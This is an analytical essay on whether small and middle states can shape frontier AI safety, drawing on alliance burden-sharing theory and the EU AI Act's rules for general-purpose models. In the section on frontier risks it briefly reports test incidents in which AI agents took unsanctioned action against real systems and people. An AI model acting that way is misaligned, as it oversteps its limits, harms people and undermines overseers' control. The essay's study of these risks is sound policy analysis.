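# Can small and middle states shape frontier AI safety through alliances?

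## Who the small and middle states are, and what influence would mean

Frontier AI safety is the work of keeping the most capable AI models from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the models act in ways nobody intended. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, every model at the frontier of capability from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, counts 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong.

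The risks of frontier AI reach far more countries than the industry does. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the example of a model that can produce sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether the model has that ability, and people can then make the images wherever the model is available. A government in Peru or Kenya has to deal with the consequences but can neither license nor tax the developer. Such a government can try to change how companies build and release their models, usually with other states. Or it can leave safety to others and benefit from whatever protection results, which economists call free-riding.

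### Frontier models and frontier risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. General-purpose models are the wider class that can do many kinds of task, whether or not they are near the state of the art. Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of choice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose writing group came from Chinese institutions, defines it by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) draws the line at 10^26 computing operations used in training, including later fine-tuning.

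A computing threshold is easier to apply, but it can misclassify models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would put it below California's threshold. But GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch's capability index than xAI's Grok 4, which took perhaps seven times as much computing. Epoch marks both computing estimates as speculative. Even so, capability looks like the better test of who is at the frontier, with computing power as a rough substitute.

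Two risks make these models a matter for foreign ministries as well as consumer regulators. One is serious misuse, above all in cyberattacks and in biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people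 during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. An agent that misbehaves in a test its operators can stop is not yet fully out of control, but it is much closer than the earlier judgement implied.

### Small states and middle powers

Neither "small state" nor "middle state" has an agreed definition. Some studies of small states have included Turkey and Spain, while others have looked only at tiny islands. In *Small states, great power?*, the international relations scholar Tom Long (2017) doubts that any cut-off by population or national income can settle the matter. He instead treats a small state as one that is the weaker party in its main relationships and cannot change them alone. Countries as different as Honduras and Switzerland can both be small in this sense, and so can Germany when it deals with the United States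 on frontier AI.

"Middle power" is the more contentious label. The term has a long history, but Canadian and Australian diplomats brought it into modern use in the 1940s, when they wanted a larger role for their countries in the new United Nations. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds no accepted criteria for it and no agreed list of members, so governments can claim or refuse the label. He thinks France and Britain might refuse it because they are former great powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. He also cites Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, who finds it easier to define middle powers by what they are not. They cannot impose their preferences on the world or even on their region, he says, but unlike minor powers they have the diplomatic capacity to influence particular fields.

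Some scholars would drop the term "middle power" altogether. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, distinguish four rival definitions, based on the role a state plays in international institutions, its rank in size and strength, its behaviour, and what its government calls itself. They argue that all four carry over an assumption from the 1940s that middle powers are outward-looking, work through multilateral bodies and behave as good citizens. They tested that assumption on Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico over two decades and concluded that the concept no longer helps tell these states apart or explain what they do. Higgott (2026) is less drastic, calling the good-citizen model outdated and describing today's middle powers as pragmatists who hedge between the major powers issue by issue.

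Writers on AI use "middle power" in a narrower sense that avoids most of this dispute. They mean a state that hosts no frontier developer of its own but has the market, industry or expertise to matter in how AI is governed. Schwab and colleagues chose a definition of this kind because such a state cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model. The definition does not imply that these states will behave well or agree with one another. It also overlaps with "small state". Singapore, for example, is small relative to the United States and China but is a middle power because of its expertise.

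Britain, France and Canada put the definition under the most strain.

Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer, is based in London and owned by Alphabet, an American company. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, described it in the trade publication Capacity as a firm "with roots on both sides of the Atlantic". Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models under both countries, while Stanford HAI credits DeepMind's research to Google in its ranking of organisations. Schwab and colleagues include Britain among their twenty middle powers, but their test is where a developer has its headquarters, so Britain's inclusion fits only if they treat Google, rather than its London subsidiary, as the developer.

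Britain probably does count as a middle power, since its American owner has the final say over what DeepMind trains and releases. But it is an unusual one, because its officials have ready access to a frontier developer's researchers and have used it. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 DeepMind and the government agreed on a partnership that includes joint research on making AI decisions safer and easier to interpret. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* adds that the two had already worked together for two years, including on testing frontier models, and would now share data and publish jointly. Chile or Portugal could not copy this through effort alone, so British successes are weak evidence of what middle powers in general can do.

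France has Mistral AI, which trains and releases its own general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues place it below the frontier because its estimated training compute falls short of California's threshold. That threshold may also exclude GPT-5, so capability scores are a useful second check. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about twelve points below OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, and about seven points below a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek released the same month. France therefore counts as a middle power on either test. It also still depends on American suppliers, even with Mistral. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Mistral also gives France a company to protect, and a government with a domestic company just behind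 the frontier may want lighter rules than a government without one.

Canada's case resembles France's on a smaller scale. The Canadian company Cohere also trains and releases general-purpose models but falls below the compute line. These classifications could change. Schwab and colleagues date theirs to 30 July 2026, and Britain is trying to change its position. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes a British company, Cosine, that is training what it calls a frontier coding model under a £500 million government programme, with delivery due in late 2026.

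### Where a weaker state gets its power

If a small state is by definition the weaker party, its successes need explaining. Long offers three sources of power that could explain them.

Intrinsic power comes from something the state itself has, such as Panama's canal. Even while the United States still controlled the canal, Panama used the canal's location on its territory to win major changes in American policy, although this took nearly a decade. Having the asset is never enough, because a government also has to find a way to grant or withhold what another government cares about. Long points out that in the early years of Middle Eastern oil, the British and Americans who extracted it gained more power from it than the states where it was found.

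Derivative power is a small state's ability to get a stronger ally to act for it. Portugal, for example, cultivated the branches of the American military and used their support to pursue wider aims in Washington. Derivative power can achieve far more than a small state could alone, but only on specific matters, and the small state gives up control of the result once the ally takes over.

States exercise collective power when they act together to achieve what none of them could achieve alone. Small island states banded together over climate change, pooled their votes and won a special status for "small island developing states". Long calls their success partial. He expects a great power to override a coalition of small states when its fundamental interests are at stake, at least in the near term. He gives coalitions better odds where the great power's interests are vague and the agenda is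 still open.

In practice, states combine these sources of influence. Panama, for example, also gathered support for its claim from many other small and medium-sized states. All three sources work best where the weaker side cares more. Long notes that an issue that matters intensely to a small state is often peripheral to a great power with global concerns, which leaves room for a concession. Frontier AI fits that pattern poorly because Washington and Beijing both treat it as central to their rivalry. Smaller states therefore probably have more influence over the details of testing, reporting and access than over whether the race continues.

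### What there is to influence

Long starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Anyone who says that a middle power has influence over AI therefore has to say who B is and what B did differently. There are four main candidates, and some matter much more than others.

The wording of declarations is the easiest thing for small and middle states to influence. Any participating government can propose a sentence, and a host has a good chance of getting its own included. A line about loss of control in a summit text places no immediate burden on companies. Its value depends on whether officials later use it as the basis for an institution, a budget or a law.

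States can also influence other states' rules by writing a law that neighbours copy or by agreeing on common standards. This matters for safety only if the rules apply to the companies that train the models. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Developers' conduct is more relevant, including what a company tests before release, which outsiders see the results, and whether it delays or withholds a model. Britain's agreement with DeepMind concerns this conduct. It gives British researchers access and a chance to be heard, but DeepMind still decides whether to release a model.

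The most valuable target, and for most purposes the hardest, is American or Chinese policy, because those governments have direct authority over the developers. Schwab and colleagues describe the view of Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, who argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative, and that middle powers would do better to govern how people use AI at home. He may well be right about binding treaties. But companies want customers abroad whatever their government thinks of foreign regulators, and Brookings observes that access to the European market has already changed the behaviour of large American technology firms. Leicht doubts that this will carry over to frontier AI, citing repeated delays to the EU's AI Act and the political fragility of enforcing it. Much of the evidence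 on that question comes from Europe.

### Three questions for any claim of influence

What did the states contribute? What changed? Would it have changed without them?

Contributions include money, staff, testing skill, a venue both rivals will attend, and access to a market or a machine that others need. They are the easiest part to document and they distinguish states that share the burden from free-riders, but they don't prove that a state had any effect. A government can fund an excellent testing institute whose findings no developer acts on, and another can get a good deal while contributing very little because it asked at the right moment.

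Showing a change means naming which of the four targets moved and comparing its position before and after. This takes careful reading for declarations and laws, but it can be close to impossible for developers, because outsiders often see only what a company chooses to publish about its own conduct. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as dataset size and training duration for several of their largest systems.

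The hardest question is whether the change would have happened anyway, because nobody can rerun the same years without the smaller states. Long raises this problem for derivative power. To show that a small state influenced a great power, a scholar has to show that the great power would otherwise have acted differently, and it is even harder to say how much of the change was due to one particular state. He recommends process-tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step from documents, dates and the accounts of those present. He says only a handful of studies have tackled the question directly.

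Published safety frameworks show how hard it can be to tell whose influence produced an outcome. In these documents, developers describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects such a document, so a European official could point to the twelve as a European achievement. But California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, also requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the same law, legislators wrote that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice. European pressure, Californian law and the companies' own habits would each lead to a published framework, so publication alone does not show which was responsible.

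The people who know most about whether a state had influence also have reasons to slant their accounts. Ministers like to claim credit. A company may present a concession as its own idea, or blame a regulator for a delay it wanted for other reasons. Some of the most important effects would leave no visible trace, such as a company quietly abandoning a risky release after talking to a foreign testing body.

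A few kinds of evidence help show whether smaller states had influence. A change that came after they acted, and before anyone else was pushing for it, is hard to explain without them. A company that behaves differently in markets where a smaller state's rule does not apply provides a natural comparison. Statements against the speaker's interest count for more than most, for instance when an American official credits an ally with an idea Washington could have claimed, or a developer complains to investors about the cost of complying with a foreign rule.

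## When small allies pay their share and when they do not

Every American president from Dwight Eisenhower to Joe Biden complained, with some justification, that allies spent too little on defence. The libertarian Cato Institute (2023) calculates that since about 1960 the United States has accounted for about 36 percent of allied GDP but more than 61 percent of allied defence spending. Economists developed a theory in the 1960s to explain such gaps. Writers on AI now use it to ask whether smaller states will help pay for safety or leave others to pay.

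### The 1966 model

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treat NATO's protection as a public good for its members. If the alliance deters a Soviet attack, Belgium is safe whether or not it paid, and its safety takes nothing away from Germany's. Defending Belgium costs almost nothing extra once the alliance defends Germany and France.

Each government buys defence until one more unit is worth no more to it than the other things the money could buy. Its allies' defence also protects it, so it can buy less of its own. Olson and Zeckhauser liken this free protection to a rise in income, part of which the country spends on other things. The alliance settles when no member wants to change its spending, given what the others spend.

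Suppose, with invented numbers, that two allies benefit from a total safety effort Q, and each unit of effort costs 1. An ally's benefit is v·ln(Q), where v measures how much the ally values safety. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. At any level of Q, a little more effort is worth v/Q per unit. The big ally's v is 8, and the small ally's is 2.

On its own, each country buys until the value of one more unit, v/Q, equals the price of 1, so the big country buys 8 units and the small one buys 2. If they form an alliance and keep buying these amounts, the total is 10, and the last unit is worth 0.8 to the big ally and 0.2 to the small one. Both values are below the price, so both allies cut back. The big ally stops cutting when the total reaches 8, where a unit is again worth 1 to it. A unit is then worth only 0.25 to the small ally, which therefore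 buys nothing and gets a fifth of the benefit for free.

The two allies also end up with too little safety. At a total of 8, a little more effort would be worth 1.25 per unit to them together but cost only 1. Their joint optimum is a total (Q) of 10, where (8 + 2)/Q equals 1. Neither ally buys the missing two units, because it would pay the full cost and get only part of the benefit.

Olson and Zeckhauser conclude more generally that the larger ally pays more than its share of the benefits, and that the alliance provides less than its members would want if they acted together. Real burdens are less uneven than in the example, since a small country would spend some of its windfall on defence. In their model, the "larger" ally is also the one that values the good more in absolute terms. That is usually the richer country, but if two allies have equal incomes, the one that fears the enemy more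 will pay more.

They allow exceptions to uneven burden-sharing in all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a country might not cut its effort at all as its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 as American strength increased.

Cost sharing is the other exception. If the big ally in the example pays 80 percent of every unit and the small ally pays 20 percent, a unit costs them 0.8 and 0.2, and both want a total of exactly 10. The small ally would still refuse, because it would pay 2 units for extra safety worth about 0.45 to it. It would agree if the split covered only the two missing units, because it would then pay 0.4 for the same extra safety. The big ally would also gain, since it would pay 1.6 for extra safety worth about 1.8 to it.

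Olson and Zeckhauser think the small ally usually has the stronger bargaining position, even if the big ally turns to threats. The big ally would lose the most by withdrawing its own contribution, so its threat to do so is hard to believe. It also has little to gain, because even a cooperative small ally adds little. And once a treaty promises protection to every member, the big ally can no longer make its strongest threat, which is to refuse protection to those who won't pay.

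### Private benefits, weakest links and best shots

Most contributions to an alliance also bring private benefits to the country that makes them. When Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, it was pursuing a national aim, but it may also have added to NATO's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that such private benefits make burdens more even and bring total contributions closer to the optimum. They conclude, oddly, that an alliance whose members distrust one another may end up with larger forces.

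The example supports them on burdens but not on the total. Suppose the small ally also gains 3·ln(1+q) from its own effort q, perhaps because the work trains its officials. One more unit of its own effort is now worth 2/Q + 3/(1+q). With Q at 8, that equals 1 when q is 3, so the small ally provides 3. The big ally still wants a total of 8, so it cuts back to 5. The burden is shared more fairly, but the total is unchanged, so neither ally is safer. The total would rise only if the 3 in the small ally's private gain were replaced by a number above 6.75, or if the big ally had a private gain too.

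All this assumes that individual efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. A weakest-link rule gives everyone the level of the lowest individual effort, just as a sea wall protects people only up to the height of its lowest stretch. A best-shot rule gives everyone the level of the highest, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and only one needs to succeed.

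Under the weakest-link rule, the small ally stops at 2 units of effort, because any more would cost it more than it is worth to it. Effort by the big ally above 2 is then wasted, so Q stays at 2 unless the big ally also pays for more effort by the small one. Each further unit of safety costs the big ally 2, one unit at home and one abroad, and this is worth paying until Q reaches 4, which is below the joint optimum of 5. The subsidy also creates a new problem, since a small ally that expects it has a reason to stop paying for its first two units.

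Hirshleifer found that underprovision is usually milder under this rule than when efforts add up. If v is 5 for both allies, each provides 5, which is also the joint optimum, because neither can count on the other to make up for providing less. The shortfall in the example comes from the allies' inequality.

Under the best-shot rule the big ally provides 8 units and the small one nothing, as in the original model. If the small ally has a private reason to make some effort, the big ally can cut back in the original model, but under the best-shot rule it must still provide all 8 units because the small ally's effort adds nothing to either ally's safety. The small ally would do more good by contributing to the big one's project. Hirshleifer concluded that the best-shot rule makes underprovision worse. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of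 Public Goods*, then ran experiments in which people contributed one after another. Free-riding followed the predicted order, lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. They also note that people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts.

### How well the theory fits real alliances

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on 14 NATO members in 1964. They ranked the countries by national income and by the share of income spent on defence, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. This is unlikely to be chance. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9 percent of its income on defence, and Luxembourg came last in both at 1.7 percent.

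Portugal is the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7 percent, more than anyone except the United States. Without Portugal, the correlation in the same table is about 0.73. Without the United States, it is about 0.36, too weak to rule out chance with so few countries. So the result depends heavily on one very large ally with commitments around the world.

Olson and Zeckhauser's most interesting test concerns the alliance's shared pipelines and depots, which members paid for by negotiated percentages. Their model predicts that cost sharing should remove the usual pattern, in which larger members pay a larger share of their income. On these projects the pattern reversed, and smaller members tended to pay the larger share, with a correlation of −0.54. Olson and Zeckhauser take the contrast as evidence for their mechanism. However, the projects were built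 on the European continent and became the property of the host countries, so private benefits could explain part of the contrast.

Plümper and Neumayer (2015) argue in *Free-riding in alliances* that the correlation in the main NATO test cannot show that Denmark was free-riding. The United States had troops in 150 countries, while Denmark's interests hardly reached beyond the North Atlantic, so America would have spent a larger share of its income on defence even without NATO. Plümper and Neumayer also cite later work in which the correlation fell to 0.099 by 1975. Todd Sandler and John Forbes, who calculated that figure, attributed the fall to NATO's change of strategy in 1967. The alliance came to rely less on nuclear deterrence, which covers every member, and more on weapons that mainly protect the country that owns them, so the private part of the benefit grew.

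Plümper and Neumayer therefore looked at changes in spending, reasoning that a country with worldwide commitments has a higher budget every year but need not raise it faster. For 12 of the smaller allies from 1956 to 1988, they estimated how strongly each ally's spending grew when American spending grew, and how strongly it grew when Soviet spending was growing faster than American. They called an ally a free-rider if the two responses added up to less than 1. If both superpowers raised spending by 3 percent, for example, an ally that raised its own by 1 percent counted as free-riding.

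Nearly all the allies fell short. Only Portugal clearly passed, with a sum of about 1.1, and it would not have passed without its years as a dictatorship. West Germany scored about 0.6 in the main estimate, but its result in one of the alternative estimates was high enough to leave its case open.

Size and free-riding were almost uncorrelated across the 12 countries (0.10). Britain, the second-largest spender in the alliance, had the lowest sum, about −0.4, while Norway, a much smaller country, reached 0.5. Nearness to the enemy mattered much more. Allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country, or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, free-rode less, though Turkey bordered the Soviet Union and still scored about −0.2. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that their method would miss free-riding by a country that began with a tiny budget and then raised it at the American pace.

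*Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021), the broadest test, casts further doubt on the role of size. It compared changes in members' military spending with their share of allied GDP across 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, and found little evidence that states with a small share free-rode. Most of these alliances were nothing like NATO, so a theory that held only for NATO would be a poor guide to coalitions on AI.

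Bargaining may explain differences in allies' military spending that their size does not. According to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, allies pay more when they face a serious threat and fear that their protector might leave. In the 1970s the United States was much more successful in pressing South Korea to build up its defences than Japan, although Japan hosted as many American troops and had an economy 25 times larger. South Korea shared a border with an enemy, while the sea protected Japan. Protectors also tolerate low spending when they want something else, such as bases or trade agreements, or when they would rather not have an ally strong enough to act independently.

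Low spending is not reliable proof of free-riding. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries linked by defence agreements spend less mainly because cooperation makes them more efficient. Likewise, a national AI safety institute with a small budget may be doing its share if it divides the work well with others.

On this evidence, a state's exposure to a danger and its fear of losing protection predict its contribution better than its size does. If that carries over to AI, the states most likely to pay towards safety are those that feel directly threatened by a model or worry about losing access to one.

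### Four kinds of AI safety

"AI safety" covers several goods, and the theory predicts different things for each. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the general case that markets will provide too little of it. A company bears the full cost of making its model safer, while most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the company. Governments are also tempted to let others spend. Blomquist and colleagues then ask which parts of safety depend on everyone's combined effort, which on the weakest participant and which on a single success.

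Published research fits the original model best. Anyone can read a paper on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge, and reading it does not use it up. Contributions mostly add up, so a small state has reason to wait for others unless it also gains something privately, as it often does. A government whose staff run their own tests, for example, gains people who can judge the systems its hospitals and ministries buy, expertise it cannot get by reading someone else's paper. This kind of gain raised the small ally's effort from 0 to 3 in the example, but the big ally cut its own effort by the same amount. Public research therefore adds most where the leading companies were not going to do the work anyway.

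Allies also need to be able to share safety work without harming themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from many countries, says that some safety advances give hardly any competitive edge and benefit everyone, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information. Blomquist and colleagues agree that this is true of testing protocols, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful output. But work on making advanced models reliable or aligning them with human intentions can also make them more capable, so governments and companies may want to keep it to themselves. Smaller states can probably contribute most freely to testing and monitoring, where nobody loses much by sharing.

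Access to the models is a club good, because a developer can let one more government's testers examine a model with little extra effort and can also keep them out. Free-riding is hardly a problem, because the owner can set conditions for entry. The small ally also loses its bargaining advantage. In the 1966 model, the protector could not credibly threaten to withhold protection, but a developer or its government can easily withhold a model, as Washington did to foreign users in June 2026. Small states therefore need something to offer in exchange, such as skilled testers or customers that the company wants to keep.

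Containing dangerous models comes closest to the weakest-link rule. If one company lets a model with dangerous abilities leak, or one country lets a developer run it without safeguards, people everywhere are exposed. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, where an outbreak in one place can cross any border. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules.

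Small states matter a great deal under this rule, and richer states have a selfish reason to pay for small states' safeguards. But few countries host the computers needed to train a frontier model, so the weakest link today is more likely to be a careless company in a leading country than a poor country with lax rules. That is much harder to fix, because Portugal cannot subsidise a frontier developer's security the way Washington could subsidise Portugal's.

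A safety breakthrough would be a best-shot good. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified. If somebody found a method that worked on frontier models, everyone could use it. This suggests that small states should add money and researchers to the strongest project rather than run weaker copies of it.

That advice is sound only up to a point, because nobody knows beforehand which project will succeed. A small team that repeats the leader's method barely raises the odds that at least one project succeeds, so it helps more by trying a different method. A breakthrough also becomes a public good only when its owner publishes it, and the owner may keep it for private advantage if it also makes models more capable.

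### When the strongest ally creates the danger

NATO faced an enemy outside the alliance, but with frontier AI the danger comes from the strongest ally's own companies, and this changes what counts as free-riding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. People who live downstream of a factory are not free-riding when they decline to pay for cleaning up its waste, and Peru is in much the same position when it declines to pay towards the safety of an American model.

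Now suppose the big ally is also in a race, so each unit of safety effort costs it 2 instead of 1 because the effort slows its companies against their rivals. The big ally now stops at 4 units instead of 8. At that level, another unit is worth 0.5 to the small ally, which is still less than it would cost, so the small ally still provides nothing. Safety has halved without any increase in free-riding. The small ally would gain far more from persuading the big one to return to 8 units than from anything it could sensibly provide by itself.

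Extra safety research may not end the race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival firms whose AI can advance faster than safety knowledge, which improves at a fixed pace. As the AI gets further ahead, the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits rises. Yet if both firms start with AI level with safety knowledge, then under certain conditions on how heavily they discount the future, the only stable outcome is that they race forever. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge improves almost as fast as AI can. The model leaves out governments, which limits what it can predict about a world with regulators. It does show that smaller states could pay for a lot of good research and still fail to make the leaders slow down.

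Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could make this worse, because the few companies and governments that can make frontier models safe may face less pressure to do so if safety is everyone's responsibility. They add that companies may invest less in safety if they expect to have to give the results away. Poorer countries object that shared rules could slow their development to deal with a problem they did not create. Climate negotiators met the same objection and answered it with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

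The worry about excusing the leaders seems justified, but more for some goods than others. It is reasonable to talk of a shared burden for testing methods or basic research, which many countries can produce and all can use, but misleading when a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, because that decision is the developer's own. Olson and Zeckhauser thought it pointless to lecture small allies about their fair share, since their contributions followed from their interests, and advised changing the incentives instead. In AI, the leading developers' incentives most need changing.

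One of their remedies, which suits smaller states better than lectures would, was for the small members of an alliance to form a union among themselves. In the example, five separate small allies with a v of 2 each would provide nothing beside the big ally. Acting as one, they would value safety at 10, more than the big ally does, and would provide 10 units. A union of smaller states cannot provide an American company's restraint in this way, but it can combine what its members are able to withhold. A developer can ignore a condition that Portugal alone sets for selling there, but it has much more to lose by ignoring one that 27 governments set together.

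## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to punish companies that don't comply. No member state hosts a frontier developer. The EU's influence over OpenAI or Google comes from its market of 450 million people and from applying one set of rules across that market, which prevents developers from playing one government off against another.

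### How the rules came about

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people used them for, with strict rules for uses such as hiring and few for most others. It did not account for models with many possible uses. Slovenia, a country of two million people, then took over the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU law. The presidency writes the compromise texts, and Slovenia's, in November 2021, was the first to deal with general-purpose AI by name. It largely exempted the makers of such systems.

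ChatGPT appeared a year later and changed the debate. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of "foundation models", large models on which other companies build products. That November France, Germany and Italy opposed such binding rules and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

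Those three countries hold nearly half of the EU's population, but they could not block the law alone. The Council passes most laws by qualified majority, which normally takes 15 of the 27 governments representing 65 percent of the population, and a blocking minority must include at least four governments. Any fourth country, however small, could have given them a blocking minority. In December 2023 Spain, which then held the Council presidency, reached a deal with the Parliament that kept binding duties for model makers. Belgium took over the presidency in January and put the final text to the member states' ambassadors on 2 February 2024, and all 27 approved it.

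Smaller members therefore mattered at two points in the negotiation. Slovenia used the Council presidency to spare model developers from obligations, and Belgium later used it to close a deal that imposed them. Belgium's role is easy to overstate, since the Parliament and most governments already wanted a law. But the voting rule made every small government valuable to both camps, which it would never have been in a direct negotiation with Washington.

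### What developers have to do

The lighter duties apply to every general-purpose model on the EU market. Developers must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

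Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test these models, including through simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the machines it runs on from theft.

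The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. In July 2025 the Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with companies, academics and civil society groups. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it commits to writing a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept, testing each model against that framework, and holding back if the risk is too high. It also commits to sending a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to reporting serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The tests include human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found this kind of test in only one other instrument,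 a non-binding British one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

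The Code's legal standing is weaker than its detail suggests. Schwab and colleagues explain that developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and nobody has yet finished such standards for general-purpose models. A 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry. Europe's most detailed safety rules therefore bind only the companies that chose to accept them.

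The Code is backed by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with sales of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million.

### What the compute threshold catches

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The difference matters more now that some frontier models are trained with less computing than California's threshold. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models fall outside California's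 definition of a frontier model. Most of them probably still exceed the EU's threshold, although Kaplan gave only an upper limit. GPT-5 would also fall between the two thresholds, on Epoch AI's rough estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may not cover models as capable as GPT-5 for long. If, for illustration, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of five each year, a developer could match GPT-5 with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations one year after its release, just above the threshold, and with about 2.6 × 10^24 after two years, well below it. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, companies far behind the frontier will cross 10^25 with inefficient models. A fixed threshold would then cover more of the less important models while missing some of the more important ones.

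European law partly addresses the limits of computing-power thresholds because its test is a model's capability, and exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that the model meets that test. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in which Schwab and colleagues found a definition of general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea combine a capability test with a power to designate models. In California, the legislature would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

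Designating a model for its capabilities is harder than counting its training compute, though. A developer can calculate its own training compute and report it. Under the capability test, EU officials have to notice a model, test it or find good evidence about it, and defend their decision if the company goes to court. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high, so officials who relied on them would list the wrong models. Both tests depend on officials getting accurate information from the companies.

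### Enforcement in late 2026

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could ask developers questions but could not force them to answer. It can now demand documents, test models and require access to them, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain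 how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it doesn't answer that either.

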